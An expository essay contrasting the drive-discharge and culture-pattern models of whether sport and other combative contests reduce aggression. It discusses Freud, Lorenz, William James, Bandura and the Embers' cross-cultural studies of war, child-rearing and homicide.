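# Drive-discharge and culture-pattern models of whether competitive outlets reduce aggression

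## The two models and what each predicts

Sports, games and other contests with rules let people try to beat each other without doing much damage. Scholars have long disagreed about how these contests affect aggression elsewhere. According to the drive-discharge model, a contest releases hostility that would otherwise come out as violence. In the culture-pattern model, combative contests teach people to fight and reward them for it, so societies with many such contests also tend to have more violence of other kinds. The American anthropologist Richard Sipes named and contrasted the two models in a 1973 article.

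Would people, or nations, fight less if they had a harmless way to compete? The journalist John Horgan asked this in Scientific American's *Battle fatigue* after a day of shooting plastic pellets at other men in the woods. Konrad Lorenz, who studied animal behaviour, had already answered yes. He thought international contests such as the Olympics gave an outlet to "the collective militant enthusiasm of nations". The sociologist Robert Nisbet agreed about contact sports. In a passage of *The Present Age* (1988) that Liberty Fund reprints, he wrote that football, hockey and boxing relieve pressures that were once released only in wars, madhouses and public hangings. The question is still open, at least for martial arts, which Barreira and colleagues (2025) describe as celebrated for their power to transform people but controversial for their association with violence.

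If the drive-discharge model is right, a city council could prevent violence inexpensively by paying for a boxing gym. The culture-pattern model predicts that the gym would instead teach people to be aggressive.

### What the words mean

Aggression is behaviour by which one person tries to harm another who wants to avoid the harm. Because the definition depends on intent, it includes a footballer's punch that misses but excludes accidentally breaking an opponent's leg. Boxing is an awkward case because both boxers have agreed to take punches. Anger is a feeling, and people are often angry without harming anyone. They can also harm someone without anger, as when a defender coolly trips a striker to prevent a goal. Psychologists call harm done as a means to something else instrumental aggression.

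Russell (2008), in *Sports Aggression*, follows the psychologist Leonard Berkowitz in defining competition as two or more individuals or groups pursuing the same rewards, where whatever one gains leaves less for the rest. This definition doesn't require anyone to want the other side hurt. Russell uses a separate term, rivalrous attitudes, for competitors who want to hurt the opponent as well as do well themselves. A chess final is competition but usually not aggression, while an ambush is aggression without a contest that both sides have agreed to enter.

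Combative sports matter most to the dispute. They involve real or symbolic bodily attack, the capture of territory, or openly warlike action. Garry Chick and John Loy's definition, which Goh quotes, begins with "actual or potential contact between opponents". Wrestling qualifies, as does American football, where teams fight for territory, but sprinting does not, even though it is fiercely competitive.

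Three more terms describe what an outlet might do, and writers often use them interchangeably. Venting is the act of expressing anger, verbally or physically, to get rid of it. Catharsis is a claimed result, a drop in aggression after performing, imagining or watching aggression. Someone who punches a pillow in anger has vented, whether or not catharsis follows. Sublimation is the claimed redirection of an unacceptable impulse into an activity that society values, such as sport, art or science. A surgeon who has sublimated a wish to cut people is not venting that wish while operating, and does not need to feel angry.

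### From Greek tragedy to the study of sport

"Catharsis" is a Greek word for cleansing that was also used in medicine for purging the body. Aristotle wrote in the *Poetics* that tragedy brings about a catharsis of pity and fear, and scholars still dispute whether he meant that the audience gets rid of these feelings, purifies them or comes to understand them. In 1895 Josef Breuer and Sigmund Freud used the word for a treatment in which patients recalled a buried trauma and expressed the emotion that went with it. Freud's later idea of a destructive instinct and Lorenz's idea of an aggressive drive extended catharsis to aggression. By the 1970s Albert Bandura and other learning theorists were attacking the notion of stored aggressive energy. Anthropologists had also split over catharsis. Heelas (1983), in *Anthropological Perspectives on Violence*, places Bronislaw Malinowski, partly under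 Freud's influence, on the cathartic side and A. R. Radcliffe-Brown on the other. Sipes subtitled his 1973 article "An Empirical Test of Two Rival Theories".

### The two models

The drive-discharge model holds that people naturally generate aggressive motivation, which builds up, presses for release, and falls when acted out. Kohn (1988), in *Are Humans Innately Aggressive?*, rejects this "hydraulic" model, which he describes as a reservoir that needs periodic draining. The model predicts that one outlet can substitute for another. War, a brawl and a boxing match all draw on the same supply, so more of one should leave less for the others. Many plans for peace have rested on this assumption. The anthropologist Margaret Mead, in *Warfare is Only an Invention*, identified it in William James's essay "The Moral Equivalent of War", in which James hoped to keep the warlike virtues and channel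 them in new directions.

In the culture-pattern model, people learn when to be aggressive, against whom and how, rather than drawing on a reservoir of aggression. What they learn in one part of life carries over into others. Sipes, quoted by Heelas, called this "a strain toward consistency in each culture". The model therefore predicts that a people that prizes toughness will prize it in war, in sport and perhaps in raising children. Frustration can still matter in this model. In *Aggression and Violence in Sport*, Tenenbaum, Stewart and colleagues (1997) hold that aggression is mainly learned but that frustration makes violence more likely. On their account, how a frustrated player interprets the situation best predicts whether he lashes out.

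Heelas draws nearly the same contrast, between "catharsis" and "enforcement", and adds a prediction about how aggressive displays should compare with everyday life. If people need the displays for release, the displays should contrast with everyday life, so a society that forbids anger at home and at work should be the one that needs rough games. If people stage them because their culture admires aggression, the displays should resemble everyday life. Heelas also thinks that both processes are real and that each operates under its own conditions. Sipes's two models are therefore best read as pure cases. Someone may reject both as universal laws and still think that a particular cockfight or football match works in one of these ways.

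Cornell (2002), in *On War and Games in the Ancient World*, also counts two theories but divides them differently from Sipes, treating sport as either a training for war or an alternative to it. His "alternative" category includes both the safety valve and the idea that sport and war are parallel expressions of the same aggressive tendencies. Yet he notes that these lead to different expectations, since sport and war should flourish together in warlike societies if they are parallel expressions, but not if sport is a safety valve. It is safer to sort theories by what they predict. The parallel-expression and training views then both belong with the culture-pattern model, though the reasons behind them differ.

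| Level of the claim | Question | Drive-discharge model | Culture-pattern model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across societies | Do warlike societies have fewer or more combative sports than peaceful ones? | Fewer | More |
| Within one society over time | Does combative sport fall or rise during war? | Fall | Rise |
| Within one person | Does aggression fall or rise after a combative contest? | Fall | Rise |

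The prediction about societies follows from the drive-discharge model only if societies generate roughly equal amounts of aggressive motivation. If some generate more, they might both fight more wars and play rougher games, even if every game discharges a little aggression. A defender of the model could argue this, but would then have to explain why the amounts differ, and the most obvious explanations (upbringing, admiration for warriors) are the ones the culture-pattern model already offers.

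The wartime prediction is weak for a different reason, because war can change participation in rough games in ways unrelated to aggression. Participation may fall because young men are in the military and stadiums are closed, or rise because the government wants fit recruits. Counting players, spectators or hours of training could also give different results for the same war.

### Why one level does not settle another

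The rows of the table compare different things: whole societies, one society over time, and one person before and after a match. Evidence from one of these comparisons can't be assumed to apply to the others. In an invented example, men in a warlike society score 8 out of 10 on some measure of aggression, and a boxing match lowers each man's score to 7 for the evening. In a peaceful society, nobody boxes and the men score 3. A comparison of the two societies would correctly find boxing where aggression is high, and a test of the boxers would correctly find that boxing lowers their aggression. Neither finding shows what would happen if the peaceful society took up boxing.

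It also doesn't follow that wars would be rarer if soccer made every player gentler, because governments start wars and do so for reasons of state. Kohn quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin, who says that if countries attacked each other because their citizens felt aggressive, "we wouldn't need propaganda or a draft". *Motivation and Intergroup Aggression*, an essay on the problem of reasoning from individuals to groups, likewise warns against explaining what groups do to each other by psychological variables alone. Individual feelings are still relevant to war, since governments have to find people willing to fight. But anyone who draws conclusions about war from the effects of sport on players also needs to explain how players' moods affect the decisions of states.

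### Feeling better, calming down and doing less harm

It is also unclear what an outlet is supposed to lower within a single person. Heelas distinguishes emotional catharsis, in which a person feels relief, physiological catharsis, in which the body calms down, and behavioural catharsis, in which the person does less harm to others. Researchers measure relief by asking people how they feel, and bodily arousal with instruments that record such things as heart rate. To measure behaviour, they need a situation in which the person can hurt someone, or believes they can, for instance by choosing how strong an electric shock another volunteer will get.

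A person can feel relief without becoming less aggressive. The textbook *Sociology of Sport* quotes a woman who had recently taken up boxing and said that hitting the bag got rid of the frustration of her job. As the textbook points out, she did not claim to have become less aggressive, and the source of her frustration would still be at work the next day. Relief may even make aggression more likely. If hurting someone feels good, that feeling is a reward, and people tend to repeat behaviour that is rewarded. Berkowitz, whom Kohn interviewed, made this argument against people who take their own sense of release as proof of catharsis.

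Lower physical arousal is also unreliable evidence that aggression has fallen. Arousal fades with time whatever a person does, so a falling heart rate after a fight is little evidence that fighting calmed the person unless researchers also measured people who sat quietly for as long. A person whose pulse has returned to normal may also be just as willing to retaliate.

Reduced harm is the outcome that a city council or a peace negotiator cares about, but it too can have more than one cause. Someone who has just hurt another person may hold back from doing it again out of guilt, which Heelas lists as a rival explanation for what looks like catharsis. People may also simply be busy. *Sociology of Sport* suggests that sport can serve as a "time out" from whatever is frustrating, and that chess, meditation or a good book might do as well. When violence falls only because people are occupied elsewhere,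 with no change in their motivation, the effect is called time displacement. It could make a midnight basketball league worth paying for, but it would not support the drive-discharge model, which predicts that the contest changes what players are inclined to do afterward.

### Reading the numbers

Most of the evidence consists of two kinds of number. One is a correlation, which describes how closely two things go together on a scale from −1 to +1. Height and shoe size have a positive correlation because taller people tend to have bigger feet. A negative correlation means that more of one thing goes with less of the other, and a value near zero means that the two have little or no straight-line relationship. Across societies, the drive-discharge model predicts a negative correlation between war and combative sport, and the culture-pattern model predicts a positive one. The sign alone does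 not show the cause. If the correlation is positive, sport may encourage war, war may encourage sport, or something else, such as how a society raises boys, may produce both. A clear positive correlation would therefore be stronger evidence against the drive-discharge prediction than for any particular account of learning.

A standardized effect size describes how far apart two groups are. Researchers need it because one laboratory may measure anger on a 50-point questionnaire and another on a 7-point scale. They take the difference between the two averages and divide it by the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of individual scores from their average:

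g = (average after the contest − average in the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose that people who have just boxed average 40 on an anger questionnaire, people who have sat still average 45, and the standard deviation is 10. Then g, which some researchers call SMD (standardized mean difference), is −0.5. With the groups in this order, a negative value means less anger or aggression after the contest and a positive value means more. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.5 means that about 69 percent of the boxers are less angry than the average person who sat still. The figure applies only to what the researchers measured, which here is anger, so the boxers might still be as ready as anyone else to hit someone.

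## How aggressive energy is supposed to build up and discharge

The drive-discharge model treats aggression much like hunger. The longer people go without eating, the more they think about food and the less fussy they are about it. A meal ends the craving for a few hours. In the model, aggressive motivation from some source builds up in a person in the same way. As it builds, it takes less to provoke an attack, until at some threshold a trivial insult is enough. The attack releases the motivation, and the person is then hard to provoke until it builds up again.

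In the drive-discharge model, sport releases stored aggressive energy. A man who has spent Saturday afternoon tackling people should have little left that night, so he should be less likely to respond aggressively if someone spills a drink on him.

Writers who accept this cycle differ over how much it depends on the outside world. Heelas describes an extreme version in which the drive grows simply because it goes unsatisfied, and eventually bursts out without a trigger. In a less extreme version, frustrating circumstances strengthen the drive and something has to trigger its release. In both versions, the drive persists until the person satisfies it, and a stronger drive produces a more violent display.

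### Where the motivation comes from

In his 1909 case history of a boy he called Little Hans, Sigmund Freud was unwilling to assume an aggressive instinct alongside the instincts for sex and self-preservation. Years later he added a footnote, quoted in an editor's note in Freud (1930), saying he felt obliged to assert such an instinct, which he called the destructive or death instinct. In *Civilization and Its Discontents*, Freud (1929) wrote that aggression appears spontaneously when the mental forces that normally hold it back stop working.

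In *Why War?* (1932), an exchange of letters with Albert Einstein that the League of Nations proposed, Freud argued that a death instinct works inside every living being to bring about its ruin. The instinct becomes destructiveness when the organism turns it outward. In his view, this benefits the organism, but turning too much of the instinct inward makes it ill. Aggression that a person does not express therefore does not go away. Freud concluded that nobody could suppress human aggression, but that people might try to "divert it into a channel other than that of warfare".

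He did not suggest sport as the channel. His remedies were ties of affection between people and a sense of what they have in common, which he called identification. He mentioned athletic contests only once, writing that the Greeks' shared games and oracles made their wars with each other less cruel but did not prevent them, or stop Greek cities from siding with Persia against a rival.

Sublimation would be another outlet for aggressive energy. Freud developed the idea mainly to explain how sexual energy could go into art and science, and later analysts extended it to aggression. In his letter to Einstein, Freud writes only of diverting aggression.

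Konrad Lorenz traced aggressive energy to evolution. In *On Aggression* (published in German in 1963 and in English in 1966), he argued that fighting between members of the same species is useful because it spreads animals over the available territory and favours the strongest in the competition for mates. He also thought that the urge to fight arises even without provocation. He had noticed that birds sometimes perform a display when the usual stimulus is missing, and he inferred that the threshold for the display must vary. To explain why, he imagined a tank that steadily fills with water while a spring holds its outlet valve shut. Water pressure pushes on the valve from inside, and a weight representing the external stimulus pulls on it from outside. As the tank fills, a lighter weight is enough to open the valve.

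Lorenz gives the example of cichlids, a family of territorial fish. The British Journal of Psychiatry's review, *On Aggression* (1967), quotes it at length. Once two fish in an aquarium have paired, they attack all the others. An owner who removes the victims out of kindness finds the female dead and torn apart a few days later. To prevent this, Lorenz put a second pair behind a glass partition, so that each fish attacked the neighbour of its own sex instead of its mate. When weeds clouded the glass, a male would turn on his mate. Once somebody cleaned it, a harmless clash with the neighbours restored peace between the pair.

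Lorenz thought the neighbours served as an outlet for stored aggression, but the fish could behave this way without storing any. A male that attacks whichever fish provokes it most would turn on the female once clouded glass hid the neighbours. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to isolate males for different lengths of time and see whether longer isolation made the next attack fiercer.

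Lorenz applied the same reasoning to people. He held that dammed-up aggression is most dangerous among those who know and like each other, as on Arctic expeditions, and that civilized people discharge too little of it. He cited Sydney Margolin's studies of the Ute people of the American West as evidence of the harm. According to Lorenz, the Utes suffered more neuroses than any other group because centuries of raiding had bred a strong aggressive drive into them that they had no way to discharge on reservations. The Utes' loss of their land and confinement to reservations are more obvious reasons for distress.

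The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm thought Lorenz had reached much the same result as Freud from different premises. In *The Erich Fromm Theory of Aggression*, Fromm summarized Lorenz's mechanism as aggression that flows by itself from a spring in the brain, accumulates if the person does not express it, "and eventually explodes".

In *Frustration and Aggression* (1939), John Dollard and four colleagues at Yale argued that aggression always follows frustration, by which they meant interference with someone's progress toward a goal, and that frustration always leads to some form of aggression. Two years later they softened the second claim, saying that aggression is only one of several possible responses to frustration. In their theory, aggression doesn't build up in a person whose goals nobody blocks, but small frustrations do add up. A man who misses his bus, loses an argument at work and can't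 find his keys may shout at his son for spilling milk partly because of those earlier frustrations.

This frustration-aggression hypothesis offers only limited support for sport as an outlet. Suppose a manager denies an employee a promotion, and she spends the evening at a boxing gym. By the book's own reasoning, as the 1940 *Review of Frustration and Aggression* points out, aggression could lower only her urge to attack. She would want the promotion as much as before. Grimm (2008) reads the theory more strictly. On this reading, holding back from attacking is itself frustrating and adds to the aggression, and catharsis removes only this added part. The rest lasts as long as the original frustration. Leonard Berkowitz's revision, *Frustration-aggression hypothesis* (1989), kept the core of the theory but tied aggression to how unpleasant a frustration is.

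Freud and Lorenz believed that aggression arises from within, which would mean people can only redirect it or drain it off. If it comes from blocked goals instead, people can also reduce it by removing the obstacles. For example, promoting a frustrated employee might reduce office conflict more than paying for her gym membership.

### A worked example

The cycle comes down to a line of arithmetic:

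level tomorrow = level today + inflow − discharge

The units in this example are invented because no one can measure stored aggression. Suppose the level starts at 0 and rises by 1 each day, and a person becomes violent when it reaches 10. Without an outlet, this happens on day 10. If a contest at the end of every seventh day removes 7, the level returns to 0 each week and the person never becomes violent.

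That result requires three assumptions. First, aggressive motivation must persist until something releases it. Second, outlets must be interchangeable, so that tackling an opponent uses up motivation that would otherwise have gone into hitting a neighbour. Third, the contest itself must not add motivation, as a humiliating defeat or an unfair refereeing decision might. Changing the numbers shows how much the result depends on each assumption.

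| Conditions | First outburst |
|---|---|
| No contest | Day 10 |
| Weekly contest removes 7 | Never |
| Weekly contest removes only 5 | Day 20 |
| Weekly contest removes 7, but bad feeling afterward adds 3 | Day 14 |
| Weekly contest removes 7 from a store that violence does not draw on | Day 10 |
| Weekly contest removes 7, but inflow is 2 a day | Day 5 |
| No contest, but a fifth of the level fades each day | Never |

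The last row weakens the case for outlets the most. If a fifth of yesterday's level fades before today's 1 arrives, the level approaches 5 and stays there, because at 5 the daily loss equals the daily gain. No contest is needed to limit it, so a city that built a boxing gym would see no violence afterward and might mistakenly credit the gym. There is good reason to take fading seriously, because arousal fades by itself, and Heelas, who is friendlier to catharsis than most critics, found no evidence that drives persist until people satisfy them.

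The formula also makes it easy for defenders of the model to explain away contrary results. If violence rises after a tournament, they could say that inflow was unusually high that week, or that the tournament was too tame to discharge much. The model is testable only if they commit to a prediction in advance, for instance that, other things being equal, people who have gone longer without an outlet will react more violently to the same provocation.

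### Proposals for outlets

Lorenz thought people could not get rid of aggression by breeding it out of the species, forbidding it on moral grounds or avoiding everything that provokes it. But he believed that substitute objects could satisfy the urge completely. He thought sport offered such substitutes and that the space race might also serve as a safety valve. Sports Illustrated's *Scorecard* (1966), which welcomed Lorenz as a champion of sport, reported his view that sport's main function today is the "cathartic discharge" of aggression. He hoped international contests would drain off militant enthusiasm, the shared fervour that has carried peoples into war. According to Prosocial World's *The Rats of War*, he considered the Olympics the only occasion on which another country's anthem arouses no hostility. He also wanted sports that replace war to be as dangerous as possible.

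Much of Lorenz's case for sport could be true even if aggression never accumulated. He argued that sport teaches people to control their own fighting and to play fair under provocation, and that international contests introduce people from different countries to each other and give them a shared enthusiasm. A friendly Olympics would therefore be weak evidence that anyone had discharged any aggression. Lorenz also wrote, in a passage reproduced by the blogger phillosoph (2016) in *On Aggression. Militant Enthusiasm Part One*, that norms of behaviour developed by culture matter at least as much in human society as instinct does.

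The English psychiatrist Anthony Storr went further than Lorenz. In *Human Aggression* (1968) he recommended encouraging competition in every possible field, because he thought it would reduce the kind of hostility that leads to war. Robert Nisbet was more selective. In a passage that Liberty Fund reprints, he fears for ordinary Americans who want law and order if the country ever loses its violent sports and has only track and field. Storr and Nisbet were in effect making different guesses about which activities draw on the same store of aggressive energy as violence, and the model gives no way to choose between them. If Storr was right, a chess league might be enough, whereas Nisbet's view requires physical contact.

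### William James's alternative

James's *The Moral Equivalent of War* (1910) is often grouped with discharge theories. Margaret Mead treated the essay as an outlet theory in *Warfare is Only an Invention*, and a more recent study, *A Call to Arms?*, reads James as suggesting that people "sublimate the warrior ethos". James did believe that humans inherit a taste for fighting. "Our ancestors have bred pugnacity into our bone and marrow," he wrote, and he did not expect thousands of years of peace to breed it out. But people can inherit a disposition without accumulating pressure to use it, just as someone can inherit a gift for music without feeling a growing need to sing.

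James explains the start of a particular war by looking for what stirred people up. Before the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, he recalls, every newspaper had printed the word "war" in letters three inches high for three months. He calls the belief that war is inevitable nonsense, because he thinks people make war from definite motives and can be restrained by caution and criticism.

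He worried about losing the virtues he thought military life taught, which were courage, hardiness, obedience and a willingness to put the community first. He thought pacifists would not win over their opponents until they offered another way to teach them. He therefore proposed conscripting all young people (he seems to have had mainly young men in mind) for some years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would mine coal, crew freight trains, go out with the fishing fleet in December, wash dishes and build roads. The rich among them would "get the childishness knocked out of them" and come home with more sympathy for people who do such work all their lives.

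James's plan does not require conscripts to leave the coal mine less aggressive than when they entered it. He predicts that they will be tougher, have soberer ideas and make better fathers. He also expects that, given enough time, education and suggestion, people who take pride in a conquering nation will come to take pride in other qualities of their country. This argument is about learning and does not depend on the existence of Lorenz's tank. To test it, researchers would need to look years later at the character of those who had served and at what their society had come to honour, rather than at whether miners got into fewer fights on Saturday nights.

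### Objections to energy models

In 1953, ten years before *On Aggression*, Daniel Lehrman, an American who studied bird behaviour, published a long critique of Lorenz's theory of instinct. He argued that researchers who call a behaviour innate tend to stop asking how it develops. They often relied on raising an animal alone to show that a behaviour was innate, but an animal without companions can still learn from its own body and surroundings. Lehrman also objected that Lorenz's reservoirs of energy did not fit what physiologists knew about the nervous system.

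In "Energy Models of Motivation" (1960), the British ethologist Robert Hinde argued that Freud's and Lorenz's energy models began as analogies, and that their users then credited animals with the properties of the analogy. A tendency to fight need not be stored until it is released, like water in a tank. The models can also be wrong about why behaviour stops. They imply that an animal stops when it runs out of energy, but often it stops because its action has changed what it senses. A dog stops eating when food has filled its stomach, and a cichlid may stop attacking because its rival has fled. Hinde preferred theories in which energy and the drives that supply it "have no role" (quoted in Heelas).

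*Advances in Experimental Social Psychology* (1964), which Berkowitz edited, contrasts the hydraulic model of orthodox psychoanalysis with the view of biologists at the time, who typically gave external stimuli a larger role in starting and ending instinctive behaviour. If they were right about fighting, a contest supplies a stimulus for aggression and then removes it, so the players' aggression can end without using up any stored energy.

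Lorenz (1965), in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior*, defended the idea of innate behaviour by arguing that a species gains information about its environment through evolution and stores it in its genes. This is a reasonable defence of instinct, but it doesn't answer Hinde, because genes might equip an animal to fight rivals on sight without making it restless when it hasn't fought. Scott (1968), in *That Old-Time Aggression*, accepted that fighting evolved and usually serves some useful function, and thought that no modern student of animal behaviour would dispute this. But for aggression to build up spontaneously, some change in the body must also grow between fights, as hunger grows between meals.

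Defenders of instinct could point to physiology. Heelas cites K. E. Moyer, who drew on experiments with brain stimulation, surgery, hormones and drugs to argue that innate mechanisms produce hostile responses. These experiments are good evidence that aggression has a physical basis. But Moyer describes mechanisms that produce hostility "when activated", and they could stay inactive for years until something triggers them.

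Anyone who rejects the idea of stored aggressive energy still has to explain how people stay angry. Albert Bandura attributed lasting anger to brooding. A person insulted in the morning is still angry that evening because they have gone over the insult all day, arousing the anger again each time. If Bandura is right, any activity absorbing enough to interrupt the brooding should lower the tension.

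Heelas raises several difficulties for this account. Brooding may be a result of arousal as well as a cause of it, which would explain why a hurt keeps returning however hard someone tries to forget it. Bandura used a shift of attention to explain why people calm down while watching aggression, but watching a fight seems unlikely to take someone's mind off fighting. Heelas also says that people often calm down after an aggressive display even when their attention has not shifted.

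The first of these points can be explained without a reservoir. If arousal and brooding reinforce each other, they can keep anger going for days, and the anger should subside when something interrupts either of them. Watching a fight may well distract a man from his quarrel with his boss even while it keeps his mind on violence. Calming down without any shift of attention is harder for Bandura to explain, though it doesn't show that people have become less willing to do harm.

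Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt, another ethologist who stressed the innate side of behaviour, complained of the "monistic vehemence" with which some learning theorists insisted that only their own models were valid. The complaint is fair against anyone who thinks biology has no part in aggression. Heelas partly agrees with it, and keeps a weaker version of catharsis that does not require a stored drive.

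The proposals for sport, however, depend on aggressive energy being stored. The foreword to *Aggression* (2020), Fri Tanke's Swedish edition of Lorenz's book, describes his view of drives as a product of its time and reports that extensive later research had difficulty confirming the simple model of charging and release. It adds that if aggression does not build up spontaneously, Lorenz's idea that football discharges it also fails.

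In *On Human Nature* (1978), the biologist E. O. Wilson compared aggression to a mixture of chemicals that particular catalysts can transform, and rejected the picture of a fluid pressing ever harder on the walls of its container. If Wilson was right, keeping people peaceful depends largely on keeping the catalysts away, and a rough game might be one of them.

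## How combative cultures are supposed to reproduce combat

A boy in a warlike society may grow up violent because he has watched men fight, because his parents taught him to fight, because he practised in rough games, or because fighters win respect. The culture-pattern model allows for all of these causes but doesn't specify which matter most. Anyone who wants to change a culture needs to know which they are, because banning boxing would do little good if boys learn violence mainly from their fathers.

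### Routes from one kind of combat to another

Albert Bandura's social learning theory holds that people learn aggression by watching others and seeing what happens to those who are aggressive. In 1961 Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross tested this on 72 children, most of them aged three to five, at Stanford University's nursery school. One third watched an adult punch an inflatable Bobo doll, hit it with a mallet and shout things like "Sock him". Another third watched an adult who ignored the doll, and the rest watched nobody. An experimenter then frustrated each child by taking away attractive toys, and let the child play for 20 minutes in a room with a Bobo doll. Children who had seen the attack were more aggressive than the others, and many copied the adult's blows and words.

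In a 1965 experiment, Bandura distinguished learning an aggressive act from performing it. He showed 66 children an adult attacking the doll. Some then saw a researcher reward the adult with praise and candy, some saw a researcher punish the adult, and some saw neither. Children who had seen the punishment imitated the attack least. But when the experimenter offered treats for copying the attack, imitation rose sharply in every group, so the children who had held back had learned it too. By the same logic, a people might stop raiding because raids no longer bring rewards, and the adults would still know how to raid.

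These experiments offer limited evidence about how a warlike culture reproduces itself. Hitting a doll harms nobody, so it isn't aggression as psychologists define it, and Bobo dolls are made to be hit. When researchers repeated the experiment in 1990, children who were new to Bobo dolls were up to five times as likely to imitate the adult as children who were familiar with them, so novelty may explain part of the result. The children could also imitate the adult almost immediately, whereas a culture has to pass on its habits over decades.

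Parents may also teach aggression on purpose. If a village expects raids, parents have reason to praise a son who fights back, and he may then hit his neighbours as readily as his enemies. Contests may serve as practice, since a wrestler learns holds that are useful in a real fight. Fighting may also bring status, which gives ambitious men a reason to fight. *War is not part and parcel of human nature*, an anthropologist's essay in Peace News, gives the horse-riding peoples of the North American plains as an example of cultures that taught each new generation to value courage and violence.

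Richard Sipes's own, broader explanation was that the values people attach to war and to sport "tend to overlap and support each other's presence" (quoted in Kniffin and Scalise Sugiyama, 2018, *Toward a Natural History of Team Sports*). This overlap is his "strain toward consistency".

These routes differ most in what they predict if war stops.

| Route | What should happen if war stops |
|---|---|
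| Imitation and reward | Violence falls as its rewards disappear, though adults still know how to fight |
| Parents training sons | Upbringing softens first, and violence falls when those boys grow up |
| Contests as practice | Combative contests lose their use and fade, unless people also play them for other reasons |
| Status | Ambitious men look for respect elsewhere, perhaps in combative sport |
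| Consistency of values | Other combative practices soften, or they survive and make it easier to start fighting again |

The prediction about status makes it hard to test the two models against each other. If wrestling became more popular after a people gave up raiding, the wrestlers might be releasing aggression that once went into raids, as the drive-discharge model holds, or they might only want the admiration that raiders used to get. One test would be whether men still wrestled when nobody was watching, since a private bout should release as much aggression as a public one but earns little respect.

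### Raising sons to be warriors

The anthropologists Carol and Melvin Ember studied whether parents raise aggressive sons because they need warriors. In *War, Socialization, and Interpersonal Violence* (1994), they asked why some societies have more homicide and assault than others, and they reviewed this work in *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World* (2004). They began with 186 mostly pre-industrial societies. Few had crime statistics, so two coders read ethnographers' accounts and independently rated homicide and assault as low, moderate or high. A society where murder was "practically unheard of" got a lower rating than one where homicide was "not uncommon". The coders did not know what the Embers hoped to find, and the Embers used only the ratings on which the coders had agreed or nearly agreed from the start.

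By far the strongest predictor of homicide and assault was socialization for aggression in late childhood, meaning that adults encouraged boys to fight and be tough. Harsh upbringing, a lack of parental warmth and fathers who played little part in their sons' lives were weaker predictors. Societies with more war also had more homicide and assault, but war added little to the prediction once the Embers accounted for boys' training.

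The Embers argue that frequent war leads parents to raise aggressive sons, and that these sons grow up to hurt people in their own society too, which nobody intended. If war affects homicide mainly through this training, then once we know how a society raises its boys, knowing how often it fights helps little in predicting its homicide rate.

But the same pattern would appear if training came first. A society that raised fierce boys for some other reason might have more wars and more murders as a result, and war would again add little to the prediction. The Embers also used path analysis, which estimates the strength of each link in a proposed causal chain. The chain that best fitted their data ran from war through training to homicide, with a slight direct effect of war. Path analysis is a weak guide to causal direction, though. With three variables and a link between every pair, any causal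 order fits the data equally well, so researchers need some other reason to put war first.

The Embers' evidence that war leads parents to train sons for aggression, rather than the reverse, came from pacified societies, where an outside power, usually a colonial one, had stopped the fighting. If parents encourage aggression because they need warriors, they should do so less once war ends, but there is no obvious reason to expect a change if the training causes war. The Embers compared 23 pacified societies with 94 others and found that the pacified ones encouraged aggression in boys less (p = .04, one-tailed).

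Those peoples may have been gentler all along, which could have made them easier for colonial powers to subdue. To test this, the Embers compared societies pacified more than ten years before ethnographers first described them with societies pacified later, with 30 societies in one group and 22 in the other. The societies pacified earlier scored lower on training (p = .041, one-tailed), as one would expect if parents gradually stop raising warriors after war ends.

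Both results come from the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs every society in one group with every society in the other and counts how often the society from one group scores higher. The first comparison, of 23 societies with 94, has 2,162 pairs. The unpacified society had the higher training score in 1,332 of them, or 62 percent, counting ties as half. If pacification made no difference, the figure should be about 50 percent. In the second comparison, the figure was 437 of 660 pairs, or 66 percent.

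The differences are modest, and chance could have produced them. A one-tailed p of .04 means that if pacification had no effect, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would turn up about 4 times in 100. Counting gaps in either direction raises the first p to about .085, above the usual cutoff of .05. The Embers had predicted the direction, so a one-tailed test is defensible, but the result is borderline. The second p does not match the other numbers printed with it, which imply about .024 one-tailed and .048 two-tailed. The printed .041 may be a mislabeled two-tailed value, in which case the evidence is slightly stronger than it looks.

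The bigger problem is that the second comparison doesn't rule out other explanations, though the Embers say it shows "unequivocally" that war comes before training. If gentler peoples were easier to subdue, colonial powers may have subdued them sooner, and the early group would then have scored lower even if pacification changed nothing. Colonial rule also often brought missionaries, schools and police, any of which could have changed how parents raised boys. The Embers' reading is plausible, and the two comparisons support it but don't establish it.

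The Embers' work on the causes of war gives their reading some further support. Among unpacified societies, the best predictor of frequent war was the threat of unpredictable disasters that destroy food, such as droughts and plagues of pests. Together with teaching children to mistrust others, this threat accounted for half the variation in how often societies fought. Child-rearing does not cause droughts, so frequent war seems to have at least one important source outside it, although fear of hunger could still directly lead parents to raise tougher sons. The Embers also found no significant relationship between war and any of 21 measures of harsh upbringing, which counts against the idea that people go to war to release frustration from childhood.

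Father absence is another possible explanation, since a measure of it also predicted homicide and assault. One evolutionary theory links fathers who play little part in family life to men who put more effort into finding mates. *War and the Socialization of Children* (Ember and Ember, 2007) reported results that largely count against that link.

War may also make killing seem more acceptable to adults, whatever their upbringing. The Embers cite Archer and Gartner's 1984 comparison of nations before and after major wars, in which homicide rates tended to rise whether a nation had won or lost. The rise came too soon after the wars for child-rearing to explain it. It also contradicts the drive-discharge model, under which a nation that has just fought a war should have less aggression left to release. Poverty and the spread of guns might explain some of the rise.

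The Embers proposed a better test: following the same people over time. Japan and Germany stopped fighting abruptly in 1945, so researchers could check whether Japanese adults then taught boys less about samurai heroes and whether German parents became less keen on toughness. They would still have to separate the effect of peace from that of the occupying powers, which also changed what schools taught.

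### Team games as practice for raids

Many young animals play-fight in pairs, and biologists commonly think this prepares them for real fights. Michelle Scalise Sugiyama and three colleagues at the University of Oregon asked in 2018 whether people likewise play-fight in teams to prepare for raids. They looked at hunter-gatherers because team games found only in farming or industrial societies would be poor evidence of an evolved taste for them.

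Researchers identified eight movements from accounts of hunter-gatherer raids: catching, dodging, grappling, kicking, parrying, running, striking and throwing (University of Oregon, *Early societies used games to prepare them for war, study finds*). They then searched ethnographers' reports on 100 groups of related cultures for team contact games. They found good enough descriptions for 46 of the groups, and in 39 of those, people played games that used at least four of these movements. Ethnographers had also recorded mock warfare in 39 percent of the cultures, and mock warfare among boys in 26 percent (Dolan, 2018, *Study of hunter-gatherers suggests team-based play fighting builds up the skills used*).

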